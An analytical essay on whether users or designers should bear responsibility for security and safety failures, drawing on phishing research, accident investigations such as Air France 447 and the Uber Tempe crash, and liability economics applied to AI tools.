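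Schneier's examples of better design include updates that install themselves and sandboxes, which run a program without letting it compromise the rest of the computer. Governments have since promoted similar ideas under the name "secure by design". *The Weakest Link Fallacy* points out that good designers of secure systems build in spare strength, as engineers do with planes and bridges. Emma W draws the same lesson in *Why are people, and couldn't they just not?*, written for the NCSC, and blames the systems "that enable a wrong click to have a catastrophic effect".

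NCSC's *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024) describes a real attack on a financial company with about 4,000 staff. Attackers sent 1,800 malicious emails, of which 50 reached an inbox. Employees clicked on 14 of those, and one click led to malware being installed. If all 1,800 emails had reached an inbox, the same click rate would have produced about 500 clicks. The technical defences removed most of the danger, but not all of it, both before and after employees decided whether to click. One company's good result cannot show how well such defences usually work.

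Readers of Schneier's essay raised fair objections. One reader described fraudsters who impersonate a chief executive and ask staff to wire money. A sandbox is useless against this because the fraud needs no malware and the employee has permission to make the payment. The company could require a second person to approve large transfers, but that person must also be alert to the fraud. Another reader noted that many small firms could not afford the newer isolation technology. Schneier's slogan is good advice about links and passwords, but it is less helpful for frauds that rely entirely on persuasion.

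### Users as partners

Mc Mahon calls the claim that humans are the weakest link a "thought-terminating cliché". He argues that organisations accept a user's mistake as the cause of a breach because it is easier to deal with than the poor state of their software, so the employee loses their job and the software isn't fixed. In a survey he cites, only 29 per cent of 118 senior European security professionals agreed that users' errors were dealt with fairly and transparently, regardless of seniority. Mc Mahon admits that he offers no tangible solutions.

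In March 2017, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asked security professionals to stop calling users the weakest link. "People are not the weakest link. They are the only link," Emma W, who led the agency's work on people-centred security, told a conference that year, according to dxw's *Cyber UK 2017 Conference* (2017). In Computer Weekly's *People can be strongest link in cyber security, says NCSC*, she argued that employees who fear punishment don't tell the security team which rules stop them from working. They find ways around the rules instead, and the team never learns about the workarounds.

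Dave C, a technical director at the agency, later wrote that spotting phishing emails is not the user's responsibility and that organisations must protect their staff, though Infosecurity Magazine reports that he still thought training was worthwhile. Others in the British government still use the old language. In a government blog post, *Why human behaviour is the real cyber battleground*, Rahman (2025) writes that criminals repeatedly exploit "the human link" and that around 80 per cent of data breaches involve a human element. Even if that figure is right, it measures only how often a person was involved, not whether that person could have prevented the breach more easily than anyone else.

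*Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* develops an alternative to blaming users, citing work by Verena Zimmermann and Karen Renaud on seeing people as a solution instead of a problem. It distinguishes constraining users, such as by blocking attachments, from considering them, such as by making tools easier to use. It proposes adding "enabling" approaches, which treat users as partners who can contribute to security. For example, after a phishing attack, a company would study the people who recognised and reported the email as well as those who clicked.

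Reporting often follows the maximum rule, because a single prompt report can alert the whole company. If 50 employees receive an email and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent, again assuming that they act independently. So a company can get a lot of protection from users who are mostly inattentive. It loses that protection if people are afraid to speak up, and the person who has just clicked often has the most useful information. The NCSC therefore advises organisations, in *Phishing attacks*, to measure how many people report a phishing email as well as how many click.

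People can also help in ways that are hard to automate. After a cyberattack on a German university in 2019, staff distributed new passwords for all 38,000 affected accounts by hand. During the 2017 French election, a campaign team planted false documents that named characters invented by French humorists, so that the French public would recognise the fakes but the attackers would not. These examples are anecdotal, and the article acknowledges that research on enabling approaches is still scarce and lists how to measure their benefit as an open question.

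The more flattering language can also leave users with the same work. Help Net Security's *Why I'm done calling humans the weakest link* attributes failures to technology, yet says that people become the "last line of defense" when email filters fail. *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* expresses hope that employees will feel ownership of security and do more than their jobs require. Herley would count that extra work as a cost. An employer could call its staff the strongest link, spend less on filters, and still fire anyone who clicked on a phishing email. An employer that means to treat its staff as partners should give them time for security work and stop punishing honest mistakes.

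### From passwords to AI

Herley's point about time also applies to AI. Checking a million chatbot answers for 30 seconds each would take users more than 8,000 hours. A line under every answer telling them to check important information has the same flaw as the certificate warnings, because it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

The calculation about clicks also applies to approval prompts, except that n counts one person's approvals instead of a company's employees. If each approval carries a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an AI agent do something harmful, 1,000 approvals carry about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. A user who works with an agent every day could reach 1,000 approvals fairly soon. As with phishing, it makes sense to limit the harm a mistaken approval can do.

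But the research on passwords and phishing mostly concerns well-meaning people. *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* explicitly excludes hostile insiders when it explains why organisations see users as enemies. Some AI users want to defraud or harass people, and this research gives no reason to excuse them.

For honest users, the biggest difference between phishing and AI errors is where the danger comes from. Criminals write phishing emails, and neither the bank nor the employer can make them write fewer. When a chatbot states the wrong dose of paracetamol, the product has created the danger. Its developer can try to make such errors rarer, and the deployer can decide which questions it answers. This makes the case against blaming users stronger for AI errors than it was for phishing.

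But checking an AI answer can be worth much more than checking a web address. A password gets in the way of an employee's work, whereas the father in the pharmacy case wanted a correct dose, so checking it was part of his task. At Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour, ten seconds spent reading the label would have cost him about four cents. If a serious overdose does $10,000 worth of harm, the check is worthwhile whenever it removes an overdose risk greater than about 4 in a million.

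Herley's test therefore supports asking the father to read the label, but not asking him to verify everything a chatbot tells him. It also supports asking more of the pharmacy chain, which could have set up its assistant once to ask every parent for the syrup's strength before suggesting a dose.

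## Why safety scientists treat human error as a symptom

Factory owners blamed injured workers long before security staff blamed users for bad passwords. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues retell this history in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Early mechanised factories injured many people, and owners and machine designers blamed misuse. Engineers eventually changed the machines. A 1915 safety manual recommended designing machines so that any worker's act essential to safety was "mechanically necessary" for the work to continue. Some modern presses follow this advice by closing only while the operator holds down two widely spaced buttons, which keeps both hands out of the press. Safety engineers later included the same preference in the hierarchy of controls, which ranks designing out a hazard above warnings and training.

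Carmakers long described crashes as isolated incidents caused by reckless drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer and consumer campaigner Ralph Nader answered with an argument that holds even if drivers are reckless. He drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people in a car hit its interior just after the car hits something else. Even when a driver is entirely to blame for a crash, the manufacturer's design determines whether the steering column goes through his chest. Carmakers can therefore prevent many deaths even when they can't prevent the crash.

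### Faulting the person or faulting the system

The usual terms for this dispute come from the psychologist James Reason's *Human error: models and management* (2000), an article for doctors. People who take the "person approach" attribute an accident to the forgetfulness or carelessness of whoever acted last, and respond with discipline, retraining and posters. People who take the "system approach" expect mistakes even in good organisations, so they examine working conditions and the defences that should have caught the mistake. Reason called earlier decisions that make mistakes likelier or more harmful, such as understaffing a ward, "latent conditions". Nobody can predict which tired nurse will misread a label, but an organisation can find and fix latent conditions before an accident.

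Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues consider this model outdated because it treats failures as random. The same objection applies to the earlier estimate that one question in a thousand would end in a paracetamol overdose. If the pharmacy stops checking because the model is usually right, and the father doesn't check because he trusts the pharmacy, the failures are not independent and overdoses will be much more common than estimated.

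The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. This made the accident much worse, though it was a reasonable response to what the instruments showed. Perrow concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth the risk.

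Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its users and managers, and thinks engineers can design for it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology uses her work to distinguish safety from reliability. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. A system can also be dangerous even if every part works. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant had given the correct dose for the syrup the chain sells, and the father had measured exactly that dose from an accurately labelled bottle bought at another shop. His daughter could still have had an overdose, because nobody had made sure that the answer matched the bottle.

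Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble, so an investigator has to explain why the action made sense to the person at the time. He calls this the "new view". In the "old view", error is the cause of an accident, and an investigator who finds it can stop. Dekker reasons that people rarely go to work intending to fail, so if their actions look absurd afterwards, the investigator has probably overlooked something about what they knew or what pressure they were under. Sasse and Adams took a similar approach at BT when they asked why employees wrote down their passwords.

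Automation adds a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with the tasks that remain, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is hard too, because skills fade without practice and the machine tends to fail in unusual situations, which require the most skill. A more reliable machine can therefore leave its supervisor less prepared when it does fail, because the supervisor has had less practice.

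### Air France 447

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The crash of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 is one of her main examples.

Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) describes how ice crystals blocked the plane's pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, during a storm over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched itself off and alarms sounded. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand at high altitude. They put the plane into a climb and it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Four and a half minutes after the probes iced up, it hit the ocean, killing all 228 people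 on board.

The plane's design made the stall harder to recognise. France's air accident investigators reported in 2012 that the flight computers had dropped the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the plane. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

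The investigators found that the crew had reacted incorrectly, but also pointed to gaps in training and poor cockpit communication, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Elish argues that the autopilot had done what its certification required, and that no certification covered how pilots and automation work together. The pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could officially have malfunctioned. That explains why they were so easily blamed, but it does not show that they flew well. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

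French courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the crash. In April 2023 a court found that Airbus and Air France had made errors of "imprudence" but acquitted them because it found no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It found that Airbus had underestimated the problem with the probes and had not properly informed airlines' crews, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for such a failure. The presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against" the pilots and that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

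In its statement *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French airline pilots' union SNPL welcomed the convictions. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Both companies have said they will appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions are not final.

The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" while accepting that the pilots may have made errors. This is too simple as an explanation of the crash, because it moves all the responsibility from the pilots to the companies, but it is easier to defend as a judgement about blame. The companies had time to study the problem with the probes and warn or train crews, while the pilots had four and a half minutes to respond.

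### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. Each car had one employee in the driver's seat, who had to watch the road and take over if the software failed. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was the employee in the driver's seat.

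The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal fault. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each switch it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its employees to expect them.

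The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if a crash was unavoidable. It therefore sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently about 0.2 seconds before impact.

Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where investigators concluded she had put her phone. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause.

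It then listed what Uber had done to make that failure likely and deadly. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second employee from each car so it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the employees, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, occasional checks over less than a year caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

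The NTSB's explanation of the distraction is close to Bainbridge's. People are "very poor" at watching automation for failures, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), board chairman Robert Sumwalt used Dekker's metaphor, calling the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

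When Uber resumed testing that December, it had put a second employee back in each car, begun monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's braking switched on. It had also changed the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber could have prevented the crash in several ways that did not depend on Vasquez.

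Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez differently. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

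The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a colleague, a crash was only a matter of time. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on a different phone. If that is true, some of the distraction came from the job. But she had given NTSB investigators a different explanation, that she had been using the car's control tablet, and the agency's data contradicted it.

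The Tempe crash is a less clear case of a moral crumple zone than Air France 447. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a simple rule against phones, and nothing sudden or confusing happened until the last few seconds. She had enough control to deserve some of the blame. Kroll and colleagues apply Elish's term to her whether or not she could have helped prevent the crash, but she has a much weaker excuse than someone who had almost no control. The stronger complaint is that nobody else faced charges. Uber had given her a task people are known to do badly, and had removed both the colleague and the braking system that could have made up for her inattention.

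### The same pattern in AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies and the organisations that use their products now do the same thing to operators and users. Designers leave difficult decisions to whoever uses the system, and can then describe a bad outcome as misuse. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug that is unsafe for the patient, and the hospital blames the nurse whose job was to review its advice. A hospital that relies on the nurse's judgement can avoid asking whether the chatbot was suitable. The nurse also needs to know when the chatbot tends to fail, but such tools often omit or obscure this information.

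A person in this position may not know whether to obey the machine. Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision in which this question was decisive. The best-known case happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. An automatic warning system told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other plane's crew also descended, following their own automatic warning, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. Telling people to use their judgement helps little if nobody has decided which instruction takes priority.

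These examples make the argument plausible, but they don't show how often AI users are blamed for a product's faults. The nurse is hypothetical, and the real disasters mostly come from other industries. The analogy also fits employees better than people at home, whom no employer has trained or told to use the tool.

Many technology companies already treat errors as symptoms when they handle their own outages. They use a discipline called site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If failures exceed that limit, engineers can delay new features, and after a failure they study what went wrong in the system. Kroll and colleagues think the method works because managers have committed to valuing reliability, which also serves the business in the long run. But where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they expect it to need outside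 pressure such as regulation.

Dobbe finds the habit of focusing on users in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which 96 experts wrote for an international summit. The report warns that malfunctions can cause serious harm "even when users have no intention to cause harm", and calls such harm unintended. Dobbe argues that once developers know their models malfunction in certain ways, they can foresee the resulting harm, even if it surprises the user. He thinks calling harm unintended because the user didn't intend it could shift responsibility to people who lack the knowledge to prevent it.

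This reads a lot into one sentence. The experts were separating malfunctions from deliberate misuse, and saying that users meant no harm does not make users responsible for preventing it. Dobbe has a stronger argument about the report's definition of a "system", which combines models with components such as filters and user interfaces but leaves out the people who use them. That definition makes it easy to overlook remedies outside the software, such as working procedures, training or a ban on certain uses.

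### When blame is fair

When an accident has many causes, each contributor can blame the others, so explaining it as a system failure may leave nobody accountable. This can help companies, as it did in the 2023 acquittals over Air France 447, when the court accepted that the companies had made mistakes but could not connect those mistakes firmly enough to the deaths. A developer whose model gave bad advice could likewise say that the deployer chose the use and the user ignored the warning. Kroll and colleagues recognise this as the "problem of many hands" and observe that organisations with good safety records share safety work widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. That is workable inside one company, but harder when the developer, deployer and user are strangers connected only by terms that one of them wrote.

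Some acts are reckless, too. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the board's findings on Tempe but added his own statement. He pointed out that Vasquez knew the rule against phones, though he too attributed her behaviour to complacency after 73 successful trips. Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk, and Landsberg argued that "everyone has some responsibility for intentional acts regarding their own safety". Kroll and colleagues think investigators should generally assume that the people operating a system acted in good faith. That is sensible for pilots and nurses, but not for someone who uses AI to commit fraud.

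Medicine has tried to treat error as a symptom while still holding individuals responsible. The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals should not blame staff for honest slips, but should penalise those who repeatedly ignore a proven safety rule such as cleaning their hands. Before penalising anyone, they argued, the hospital should explain the rule and make it easy to follow. Sasse and colleagues had proposed much the same sequence for passwords.

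Kroll and colleagues also reject concern about AI as a disaster in itself and about hypothetical future systems. They say this concern ignores the lessons of safety science and distracts from how accidents arise in real organisations. That claim is disputed, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists loss of control among the risks of malfunction. Past disasters do not settle the dispute, since one of Perrow's main lessons was that designers fail to imagine how complex systems can go wrong. Whether a nurse should take the blame for a chatbot's error does not depend on who is right.

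Dekker answers the charge that his view excuses everyone by proposing a "just culture", the subject of his 2007 book, where people can report honest mistakes without fear but still answer for what they did. Reason had suggested asking whether someone else with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will achieve little. The test gives no clear result for Vasquez, because at least 18 other operators had broken the phone rule and nobody knows how many never did.

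Dekker doubts that any test can find a natural line between error and recklessness. People judge the same act more harshly once they know someone died, so he cares most about who draws the line, and wants people who understand the work to help draw it. In later work he proposed asking who was hurt, what they need and who has an obligation to provide it, which could be a company as easily as an employee.

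A just culture has limits. It does not bind prosecutors, so it could not have protected Vasquez. The employer usually controls the process and can exclude its own decisions from review. A just culture also depends on colleagues, training and a way to report mistakes, and the father in the pharmacy case had none of these. The chain could at least provide a way to report mistakes, so that a parent who noticed a wrong dose in time could flag it before the assistant gave the same answer to someone else.

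## Placing the duty on whoever can best prevent the harm

Dekker asks who has an obligation after an accident, and the economic counterpart is to ask who could have prevented it most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law around this second question in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Preventing every accident would cost more than the accidents do, so some are worth tolerating.

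Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider" is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, even when it has done nothing wrong, it will prevent whatever is worth preventing without a court telling it how. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972, choosing instead the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the comparison. This matters for AI because a user who could prevent a harm in ten seconds may not know that there is anything to prevent.

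### Comparing costs

Negligence law uses a similar comparison. In 1944 a tug's crew adjusted some mooring lines in New York harbour, and a barge later broke loose, hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. He reasoned that a person should take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Under this test the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, so it could not recover the full cost of the sinking. Hand applied the test to a victim, and courts can apply it to users as readily as to companies.

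Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P in the Hand formula should be the reduction in the probability of harm. With that change, the formula is the same as Herley's test for security advice.

Often both sides can take care. Economists write the problem as choosing x and y to minimise

x + y + p(x, y)L

The developer spends x on care, the user spends y, including time, and p(x, y) is the resulting chance of a harm that would cause a loss of L. If the best combination has both sides spending something, one more dollar of care from either would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss, so −L × ∂p/∂x = 1 and −L × ∂p/∂y = 1. If even the user's first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, the best y is zero.

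Liability rules determine which of these costs each side has to consider. As with moral hazard, if one side bears every loss, the other has no financial reason to spend anything. The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that two other rules do better. The first makes the developer pay only if it spent less than the best x. The developer therefore spends that amount, and users, who bear the remaining losses, have a reason to choose the best y. The second makes the developer pay for all harm except harm to users who spent less than the best y. Both rules produce the same care, but users bear the unavoidable losses under the first and the developer bears them under the second.

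These results assume that courts can work out the best x and y, that both sides know the risk, and that the developer can afford to pay. Courts may be bad at the first. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* calls product liability's record mixed, partly because courts make unpredictable awards and handle uncertainty poorly, which harms new products most. Courts have less to work out under Calabresi's approach, because they must identify the party best placed to reduce the risk but not the exact amount that party should have spent.

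### A worked example

Suppose a million people use an AI tool to fill in their tax forms, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of losing $10,000 through an error. All the numbers are invented. Expected losses are $10 per user a year, or $10 million in all. Each user could halve their risk by checking the form, which takes $30 worth of time. The developer could remove 80 per cent of the risk with a design change costing $4 million a year.

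| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Users | $30 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| Developer | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Both | $34 million | $1 million | $35 million |

Checking by users costs $30 million and saves $5 million, while the design change costs $4 million and saves $8 million, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. Making users bear the losses would not get them to check, because checking costs them six times what it saves. The developer would have no liability to avoid, so it might leave the design alone, and society would then lose $10 million a year instead of $6 million.

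Users are unlikely to solve this themselves by paying $4 more for a safer tool that saves each of them $8. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people would strike such bargains whoever was liable, provided that bargaining cost nothing. But a million people cannot easily negotiate over one design, and third parties take no part in the bargain. Few customers will pay extra to reduce a one-in-a-thousand risk they cannot see.

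The result depends on the numbers. If checking took only 50 cents' worth of time, it would be worth doing with or without the design change. Checking would also reduce losses to $5 million, so a design change that removed 80 per cent of them would only break even. A developer could then argue that careful users make a safer design unnecessary, but only if users do check. If half of them don't, losses are $7.5 million and the design change prevents $6 million of that, which is more than it costs.

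Suppose a lawyer can spend $50 checking a citation supplied by an AI tool. If the citation has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is $250, so a check that catches every false citation saves $200 on average. If the developer halved the error rate, the expected loss would be $125 and the lawyer should still check. The developer might also be able to reduce errors cheaply by linking the tool to a database of real cases, but checking would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell below 1 per cent.

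### What happened when liability moved

Governments and courts have sometimes moved losses from one party to another, which partly tests the theory. In an early comparison, the computer scientist Ross Anderson described in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash machine withdrawal. After a court believed a customer over her bank's experts, American regulators required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers who complained that they were lying, were mistaken, or had been robbed by friends or relatives.

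British banks blamed disputed withdrawals on careless customers. They argued that a computer fault would produce disputes all over the country, whereas most of the withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace. Anderson pointed out that bank employees who stole cards and PINs also tended to use nearby machines, so the pattern was equally consistent with theft by the banks' own staff.

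The banks' position also kept them from learning how often they were wrong. Branch staff sent complainants away, and nobody kept central records that might have revealed patterns of fraud. In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily withdrawals. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the official estimate of the error rate rose in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have a problem.

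Generous refunds led to some false claims by customers, which cost the average American bank an estimated $15,000 a year. Anderson considered this minor, and he thought the refund rule had helped promote security technology such as encryption and video. But he did not measure fraud rates in Britain and America before and after the rule, and the two countries' banks differed in other ways. He was also advising customers who were suing British banks. He gives good evidence of how the British approach hid the banks' mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how much fraud the American rule prevented.

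In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim, even though the victims approved the payments. The firm that received the money pays half of the reimbursement, which gives it a reason to look for accounts that criminals use.

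Customers must still pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer their bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank requires one. A bank can refuse a claim from a customer who falls short of this standard, and can deduct up to £100 from any claim it pays. The rule does not cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes over the quality of goods.

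Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of all such losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54 to 65 per cent, but the total they reimbursed stayed about the same because there was less fraud. Firms' other costs, mainly for preventing fraud and handling claims, rose by £44 million to £56 million a year.

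The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, has since reported that firms repaid 88 per cent of the money lost in scams that the rule covers, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026 (PSR, 2026). They rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious.

These results do not prove that the rule caused the whole fall. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group to compare them with. Its data cover only the first year, and many victims of long-running scams had not yet come forward. Some fraudsters may also have switched to methods outside the rule. But fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, as one would expect if the firms with the most room to improve responded to the new costs. Many firms also told the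 evaluators that the rule was an important reason they strengthened their controls.

The evidence against moral hazard is weaker. Frontier Economics cites survey evidence that only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy, and people who don't know about a refund can hardly become careless because of it. Carelessness could grow as more consumers learn about the policy.

American aviation provides the main evidence on the other side. A 1994 law freed makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old, so owners and pilots could no longer expect compensation from the maker. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cut-off to estimate how liability affected accidents. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the end of the makers' liability was associated with a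 fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident.

Usually, when liability moves to consumers, producers change the product at the same time, so nobody can tell which change affected accidents. Here the makers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the fall in accidents must have come mostly from the people who owned and flew them. This is a problem for the view that compensation hardly affects people who already risk injury. Pilots risk their lives, yet they or their aircraft's owners still seem to have responded to losing a possible payment.

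The same feature limits what we can learn about AI from the study. It cannot show whether makers design new planes less carefully when they expect less liability. An aircraft maker can do little about a plane it sold 18 years ago, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can change it for every user overnight. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer is in a position closer to the aircraft maker's. Pilots are also trained and can choose when to fly, so they have more ways to reduce the risk than most chatbot users do.

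The British and American findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Banks could watch for suspicious payments and block accounts, and pilots could decide whether and how to fly. In both cases losses moved to a party that could help prevent them, so neither case supports putting losses on people who cannot.

### Who experts and the public think should act

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts typically rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and rated that of governments, regulators and standards bodies about as highly. They rated users and other affected people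 as the most vulnerable, but gave them much less responsibility for prevention.

It is somewhat unclear how much less responsibility the experts assigned to users than to developers. Saeri and colleagues report in their results that users and affected people had at most "moderate" responsibility, but in their discussion they describe users' responsibility as moderate to high for many risks. On either reading, the experts thought developers should do more than users.

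Some experts disagreed. One compared AI to knives, arguing that if the law held makers more responsible than attackers for knife crime, makers would produce blunt knives and attackers would use clubs. The warning is fair for deliberate misuse, but the expert was discussing unfair discrimination by AI, which a user may not intend or even notice. Someone who asks an AI tool to rate one job application cannot tell from the answer whether the tool favours men. An employer with thousands of results could test for this, as could the developer before release.

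Another expert objected to making model developers primarily responsible for security flaws, because the organisation that deploys a model controls the system around it. This objection is stronger, but it supports giving more of the duty to deployers, who can often restrict what a model has access to, and not to individual users.

The study is a limited guide to who should bear a duty. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and did not ask about the three separately. An expert could therefore give developers a high rating because they cause a risk, can fix it, or ought to fix it. The experts also did not assess which precautions would work or what they would cost. Many of the risks were on the scale of cyberattacks and weapons, which one careful user can do very little to prevent, so the ratings are less informative about everyday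 errors such as a wrong dose or a false citation.

The 960 members of the American public surveyed by Li and colleagues gave a similar ordering. Asked to say in their own words who should address the harms of generative AI, 48.9 per cent named governments or regulators, 46.7 per cent named AI companies and 11.6 per cent named end users. About 30 per cent described a joint effort. Those who named users mostly wanted them to check answers and think about when AI was suitable, and some added that users needed better information first.

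The percentages count only what participants mentioned, so they do not show that nearly nine in ten thought users had no responsibility. The participants were also not typical Americans, since 93 per cent already used generative AI. The earlier survey, in which respondents assigned more responsibility to individuals than to corporations, is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that anyone who wants users to act responsibly should avoid giving them "responsibility without power".

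### Four conditions for a fair duty

The cost comparison shows when a user's care is worth having, but a fair duty also requires that the user be able to provide it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that current regulation often overlooks this second requirement. The paper covers British and European rules for online platforms, personal data, financial services and AI. Its "users" are mostly organisations that deploy AI, such as banks, and even a bank can end up liable for "risks they cannot understand or control".

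Reed and colleagues explain that an AI developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The firm that adapts the model for an industry knows that industry but may not know the developer's assumptions. The bank knows what it wants the product to do, but a supplier may not have found a fault or may keep it confidential. Some faults appear only when the product's parts operate together. Reed and colleagues conclude that responsibility should depend on each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They also write that human oversight works only if reviewers have "visibility, expertise, authority, and practical capacity to act".

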